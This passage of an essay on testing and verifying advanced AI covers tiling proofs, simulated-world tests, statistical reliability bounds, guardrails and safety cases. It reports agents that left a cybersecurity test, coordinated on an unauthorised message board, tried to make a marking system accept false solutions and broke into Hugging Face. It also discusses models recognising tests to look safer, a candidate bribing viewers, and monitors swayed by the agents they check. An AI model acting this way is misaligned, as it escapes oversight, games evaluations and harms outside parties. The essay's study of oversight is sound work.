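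Soares and Fallenstein think the obstacle reveals a more general problem. Any agent that improves itself needs an inference something like "my successor thinks as I do, and my thinking is sound, so my successor's thinking is sound too." In formal logic, this inference leads to a contradiction. They also argue that even an agent that reasons mostly with probabilities might want near-certainty before rewriting itself, much as engineers use formal methods for autopilots. In *Vingean Reflection*, they explain that the first agent's reasoning matters so much because, if its later versions become far more intelligent, its mistakes in judging them could be disastrous.

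Yudkowsky's arithmetic about a billion independent modifications supports them up to a point, because ordinary testing could never show that the risk from each one is low enough. But the agent could also make fewer modifications, or keep its goals in a part of the program that most modifications can't affect.

Soares and Fallenstein defend the study of unrealistic agents with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position doesn't determine the next move the way one step in algebra determines the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer could carry out that search, but the ideal gave programmers a clear idea of what their practical programs were approximating. Tiling theorems might one day give designers of self-rewriting agents a similar ideal. They haven't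 yet, and the 2025 results still take for granted most of what a real designer would need to know.

The obstacle applies to any reasoner that tries to certify all its future conclusions in advance and with certainty. It doesn't prevent people from proving, in a stronger system or with a fixed checker, that an agent will keep a particular property. For most proofs people might want about a superhuman agent, the hard part will be stating the right property and protecting the checker.

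Current self-improving programs avoid Löb's theorem because they don't require proofs. Schmidhuber, who proposed the proof-seeking Gödel machine, co-wrote a paper on a much more practical design. The paper, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, studies coding agents that edit their own code. Such systems usually grow a tree of modified versions and favour those that score highest on programming tests. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants perform, so they also judge a version by its descendants' scores. If the same is true of good conduct, an agent that passes every ethical test could still produce descendants that fail.

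## Probabilities and tests where proof is not available

Wang and colleagues' coding agents don't use proofs because their designers accept evidence from tests. Hibbard preferred estimating and reducing risk to seeking certainty. He thought the designers of superhuman agents would also need test evidence, even for a design that somebody claimed to have proved. Chip makers test processors even when they have correctness proofs, and he expected a superhuman AI to be many orders of magnitude more complex than a processor.

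If a superhuman agent failed an ordinary test, the result might be a real catastrophe, so Hibbard describes how to test the agent in a simulated world in chapter 9 of his book.

### A test inside a learned world

The test begins with the learning agent from his own design, which watches people and surrogate agents for a period that the designers choose, then reports a model of the world. That model now takes the place of the world. The candidate agent, π′, starts from the present moment and interacts with the model by two rules:

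*a*′ = π′(*h*′)

*o*′ is drawn with probability ρ′(*o*′ | *h*′*a*′)

The candidate chooses a simulated action *a*′ based on the simulated history *h*′, and the model draws a simulated observation *o*′ in response. The system repeats this until a fixed end time, and people may look at the result only after that. Because the observations are partly random, the system runs the simulation many times to produce a sample of possible futures.

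Hibbard had worked on Vis5D, a program for exploring weather simulations, and imagined a similar way to explore simulated futures. Viewers could zoom in on a street, move back and forth in time and compare several futures side by side. The system would also calculate statistics about the simulated people, such as their health and wealth.

These futures show what the agent would try to bring about if the learned model were right, though he doesn't claim that they are accurate forecasts. The test is therefore best at exposing bad goals. His own 2001 proposal, an AI that might have altered people to make them look happier, would probably have failed it. A viewer who saw a city of surgically altered people smiling at one another would know that something was wrong, even if nobody had written a specification that forbade it. A proof can't reveal such a problem until someone writes that specification.

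The test is much worse at exposing false beliefs about the world. The dispenser's planner gave 20 milligrams a 10 per cent chance of dangerously slowing a patient's breathing, when the true figure was 30 per cent. If the simulation contains the same mistake, only 10 per cent of the simulated patients will be harmed in this way, and the planner's choice will look sensible. The fixed end also hides any harm that appears later. An agent whose goals stop at that moment has no reason to leave anything for the following day, so its behaviour near the end may be a poor guide to what it would do with a longer future.

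### Why the agent would stay inside

The philosopher David Chalmers had concluded that information would inevitably flow both ways between a simulated world and the real one. Hibbard answers mainly that the candidate would have no motive to escape, because its designers define its utility function, or its logical goals, only over simulated histories. A person shut in a simulation would want to get out because the things people care about are outside, but the candidate has no more reason to escape into our world than we have to escape into the simulation. For the same reason, it wouldn't behave well during the test just to be released.

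He allows one exception, which is that the candidate might use the real world to raise its utility in the simulated one. If it works out from the model that it is in a test, it could bribe a viewer to change the simulation in its favour by offering to work for them in the real world. For this reason, nobody may watch until the simulation has finished. By then it is too late for a viewer to help, and an agent that understands the test will know this.

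Even without a bribe, the viewers are a danger because they can see that such an agent could make them rich. Hibbard wanted the testers to acknowledge this temptation openly as part of their working culture, and he wanted the test results to be public.

The rule about viewing only blocks help from people, not from the computer. If a sequence of simulated actions triggered a fault in the simulator, the candidate might use the fault to raise its utility while nobody was watching. The argument therefore depends on the simulator having no such faults. Proof could be useful here, since the code that passes actions and observations back and forth can be small.

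The assumption about goals is harder to satisfy. Hibbard's designers write the utility function, so they can define it over simulated histories for the test and over real ones afterwards, and they have to check only that the translation is right. Developers who train a neural network can't do this. If they train it entirely in simulation and reward it whenever the simulated patients do well, "make the simulated patients do well" and "make the computer record a high score" lead to the same behaviour throughout training. The developers therefore can't tell from the training record which goal the network has learned, if it has learned either. An agent with the second goal may have a reason to act outside the simulation, because the computer that records the score is real.

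### Agents that left their test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking cybersecurity tests left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that the agents had coordinated for several days on an unauthorised message board. Some of the test problems were impossible, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The agents looked for ways to make an automated marking system accept false solutions, and the attack became part of that effort. Großmann quotes one agent that recognised the attack was outside the intended scope, noted that the task was impossible and its peers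 were already taking part, and carried on.

Unlike Hibbard's candidate, these agents did not have goals defined over a simulation. They used real software on real computers, whereas his candidate can choose only simulated actions. They could also hope to influence the system that marked their work, while his viewers arrive after everything is over. Because the test didn't meet the conditions of his argument, the incident doesn't refute it.

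It does resemble his exception, though. On this account, the agents went outside to do better in the test, and they need not have wanted freedom or had plans for the real world. An agent that cares only about its test can still do real damage if that improves its result.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May 2026, before the incident, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions. OpenAI has since moved closer to Hibbard's arrangement. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training its most capable models without live internet access and having teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also says the incident showed why OpenAI shouldn't rely on isolation alone.

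Hibbard expected that a candidate might realise it was being tested, and thought this harmless if it had the right kind of goals. It is a serious problem for present systems. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies deception by AI, reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness made models less likely to misbehave covertly. Good results may therefore be partly due to a model noticing the test.

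Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1 per cent of the tasks it believes are real, and never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 20.6 per cent of its tests, the testers will measure a failure rate of about 0.8 per cent, which is close to the truth. If it recognises 99.9 per cent of them, they will measure 0.001 per cent, which is a thousand times too low. The level found in 2025 would not have ruined such a test, but a few more increases like that one could. A model may also recognise a test without giving any sign of it.

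Publishing the details of tests may make this worse. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) in which models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks after further training on texts describing evaluation procedures. Hibbard wanted test results to be public so that people could make informed decisions about AI policy. That is still a good reason to publish the results, but developers may have to keep the tests out of the next model's training data.

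### What a clean record supports

This calculation leaves out, for now, agents that recognise tests. If a system has a probability *p* of failing in each run, independently of the other runs, its chance of completing *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this is just under 5 per cent. So if a system has completed 3,000 runs without a failure, either its failure rate is below 0.1 per cent or an event with less than a 5 per cent chance has occurred.

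Such a record bounds the failure rate at 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. After *n* tests without a failure, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The confidence level describes the method, which gives a false bound at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that this system is safe. Someone who had strong reasons to expect a fault before the tests should still have some doubt afterwards.

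The bound is useful for a prototype but often inadequate for a system in wide use. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent that performs a million tasks a day will fail about a thousand times daily. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, the safety researcher Joshua Clymer raises the problem of faults too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. Suppose an agent turns against its users in one task out of 100,000. A test of 3,000 tasks has a 97 per cent chance of missing this, but it will happen about ten times in a million real tasks.

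Developers can also get a clean record by testing many versions. A version with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without failing. If they build ten equally bad versions and release the first one that passes, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The same thing happens less visibly when they adjust a model after each failed test and rerun the same test. They need to run fresh tests on the final version and count only those results.

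### Why very low rates are out of reach

The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the safety required.

| Failure rate to be shown | Clean runs needed | Time at one run an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 125 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 342 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that the software that keeps an airliner in the air should fail less than about once in a billion hours, and that nobody can test it for that long. They also considered the usual remedy of having several teams write the program separately and using the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each failed once in a thousand hours, independently, all three would fail in the same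 hour only once in a billion hours. But engineers would have to show that the failures are independent to this degree, and testing that would take as long as the test they wanted to avoid.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how much confidence a failure-free record should give someone who knows nothing else about a program. Suppose this person initially considers every failure rate λ equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, each rate has a weight of e^(−λ*t*), and the total weight is 1/*t*. The chance of surviving another *t* hours at a given rate is also e^(−λ*t*), and multiplying each weight by this chance gives a new total of 1/(2*t*). The overall chance of survival is the second total divided by the first, or one half. Ten years without a failure therefore give only even odds of another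 ten. Claiming much better odds requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how the program works.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run many copies of a program at once. A million copies would reduce 342,000 years to 125 days. This might be practical for the dispenser's software, which is tiny. If each run of a large agent cost a dollar, the test would cost 3 billion dollars, and runs that included long pieces of work would cost far more. Nobody could arrange billions of realistic situations by hand, so they would have to come from a simulator, and the result would depend on how good the simulator was. For example, if 3,000 of Hibbard's simulated futures contain no catastrophe, this bounds the chance of one at 0.1 per cent within the learned model, but doesn't bound the chance that the model is wrong.

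The runs must also be independent. If 3,000 runs consist of thirty scenarios repeated a hundred times each, and the agent always does the same thing in the same scenario, the testers have in effect made only thirty runs, which support a bound of about 10 per cent.

### When the setting changes

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations in which people will use the system, so it can fail even after sound tests if the system is then used on a different group of people. Suppose the dispenser harms every patient with damaged kidneys, and one patient in 10,000 on the test ward has this condition. There is a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 tests will include no such patient. If the hospital then moves the machine to a ward where one patient in five has damaged kidneys, it will harm 20 per cent of the patients there.

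Attackers change the setting on purpose by sending the one message in a billion that triggers a fault. The bound also no longer applies if the agent modifies itself, because the tests were run on the old program. If an agent can recognise tests, deployment is always a change of setting, however closely the testers have copied the ward.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and that test conditions will never perfectly match real use. The company's remedy is to begin with limited, monitored use and turn the failures it finds into new tests. This is sensible when failures are small and reversible, but it works badly for a failure that nobody recovers from, because the first example comes too late.

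### Bounding harm when the world is uncertain

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to bound the probability that a particular action in a particular situation will cause harm. Their approach is related to Guaranteed Safe AI, but it starts from many theories of the world instead of one world model. A guardrail, placed like Omohundro's gatekeeper, would calculate the bound before each action and block the action if the bound was too high.

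Suppose the dispenser's planner proposes 20 milligrams. The guardrail has calculated the probability of each of three theories from the observations so far.

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The patient clears the drug normally. | 0.950 | 0.001 |
| The patient clears the drug slowly. | 0.049 | 0.200 |
| The pump is about to start doubling its doses. | 0.001 | 1.000 |

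The average chance of harm is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.049 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 1, or about 1.2 per cent. But if the patient clears the drug slowly, the chance is 20 per cent. A guardrail that applied a 2 per cent limit to the average would allow the dose.

Bengio and colleagues therefore look for theories that are both plausible and pessimistic. In a simplified version of their approach, the guardrail discards every theory whose probability is below some cutoff and takes the highest chance of harm among the rest. With a cutoff of 0.005, it discards the theory about the pump, finds that the highest remaining chance of harm is 20 per cent, and blocks the dose. That figure is a valid upper bound on the chance of harm as long as the true theory is among those the guardrail kept.

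The cutoff comes from a result about gambling. Someone who starts with 1 dollar, plays only fair games and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the chance were higher, a player who stopped at 20 would leave with more than 1 dollar on average, and the games wouldn't be fair.

Now let the gambler's fortune be the factor by which the true theory's probability has shrunk since the start. When the guardrail observes *o*, this factor is multiplied by *M*(*o*)/*T*(*o*), where *T*(*o*) is the probability that the true theory gave to *o*, and *M*(*o*) is the average of the probabilities that all the theories gave to *o*, weighted by how probable each theory is. Because the theory is true, each *o* occurs with probability *T*(*o*). The average multiplier is therefore the sum of *T*(*o*) × *M*(*o*)/*T*(*o*), or simply the sum of *M*(*o*), which is at most 1.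 The game is fair or slightly worse than fair, so there is at most a 5 per cent chance that the true theory's probability will ever fall to a twentieth of its starting value. If it started at 0.1 or more, a cutoff of 0.005 will keep it with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

Unlike the 3/*n* rule, this argument doesn't require independent observations or an unchanging setting, so it suits an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. The 5 per cent risk covers the whole future, so it doesn't grow with the number of actions. But the risk that the guardrail is set to tolerate increases with every action it allows, as it did with repeated attempts on the DNA synthesiser.

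The assumptions are demanding. The true theory, or one that makes the same predictions, must be on the list. Hibbard's doubts about unsettled physics apply here, as do his doubts about prior probabilities, because the cutoff depends on the true theory's prior probability. If this were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the cutoff would fall to 0.0005, the theory about the pump would count as plausible, and the bound on harm would be 100 per cent. If the prior halves for every extra bit of program length, a true theory 100 bits long starts at about 10^−30, and the guardrail must count any theory with a probability above about 4 × 10^−32 as plausible. Some of these theories will predict disaster from almost anything, including doing nothing.

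So there is a trade-off between a bound that may be false and one so cautious that the agent can't act. More observations make false theories less probable, but they can't eliminate a theory that agrees with the truth until the next dose. The guardrail also needs an exact definition of harm, which is difficult for the same reasons as stating ethics formally. And no computer can calculate the probabilities of all the theories exactly. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to turn their theorems into practical guardrails.

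In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose training a system to do this job. Their Scientist AI would generate theories that explain its observations and answer questions with stated uncertainty, but would have no goals of its own in the world. One use would be as a guardrail for an agent, which is close to Hibbard's separation of the agent that learns from the agent that acts. However, a neural network would have to approximate the probabilities, and the theorem doesn't cover the network's errors. If the network gave a true but unwelcome theory a probability of 0.001 instead of the correct 0.05, the guardrail in the example would discard the theory.

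### Safety cases

Someone has to decide whether this evidence is enough. In several dangerous industries, engineers set out their reasons in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Part of a safety case for the dispenser could look like this, with invented figures.

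| Claim | Evidence | Chance of failure per dose |
|---|---|---|
| The program never commands more than the recorded safe dose. | A machine-checked proof, and a review of its assumptions about the computer | 1 in a million, in the engineers' judgement |
| The pump delivers what the program commands, to within 5 per cent. | 30,000 test doses without a failure | At most 1 in 10,000 |
| The record belongs to the person in the bed. | 30,000 random bedside checks without a mismatch | At most 1 in 10,000 |

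The total risk is about 2 in 10,000. Each of the two bounds from testing has 95 per cent confidence, so we can be at least 90 per cent confident that both hold. Almost none of the risk comes from the program, so the hospital should spend any further money on the pump or the bedside checks rather than on a better proof. Writing the argument down also shows what it leaves out, such as whether the recorded dose is still safe for the patient.

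*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. On 28 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody has seen before.

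OpenAI's guidelines cover training that discourages bad behaviour, isolation of the model and live monitoring. Developers should also track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks a run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to use of the finished model inside or outside the company, according to the same report.

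*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* repeats a long-standing worry that people who set out to build an argument for safety will reason towards the answer they want. OpenAI's process is meant to counter this. 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, explains that a different team member must write a dissent looking for holes in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. Any of the senior reviewers can veto the run, and there must be a plan for pausing the affected runs if a new discovery undermines the argument. These are good precautions, but the dissenter and the reviewers all work for the company that wants to train the model.

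It is harder to find evidence for the most important claim, that the agent isn't secretly working against its developers. Apollo Research and several partners sketched a safety case for this claim in *Toward safety cases for AI scheming*, but said that it lacked details crucial to a strong case. In November 2026 Apollo began to examine four related claims at OpenAI: that training gave models no incentive to subvert safeguards, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

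The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. Suppose a monitor reviews 30,000 tasks and reports no attempts. If it would have caught every attempt, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.01 per cent on the rate. If it catches only half, the bound is 0.02 per cent, which is hardly worse. If it catches one in a hundred, the bound is 1 per cent, so the clean record is very weak evidence. The developers therefore need a reliable estimate of how often the monitor misses attempts that the agent tries to hide.

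METR's investigation shows how difficult that could be. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have detected any. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed the AI analysis, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. A monitor that isn't trying to deceive anyone can therefore still fail by accepting the reasoning of the agents it is checking. The same article reports that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to one week of the agents' activity.

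Outside assessors could make a safety case more believable, and OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two others in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects to the terms of the agreements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to give evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements instead cover short pilot projects with agreed scopes, and the assessors can speak only to certain people. Apollo can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence.

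Mowshowitz's most serious objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The dispenser's safety case would have the same weakness if nobody outside the hospital could find out whether the nurses had made the 30,000 bedside checks.
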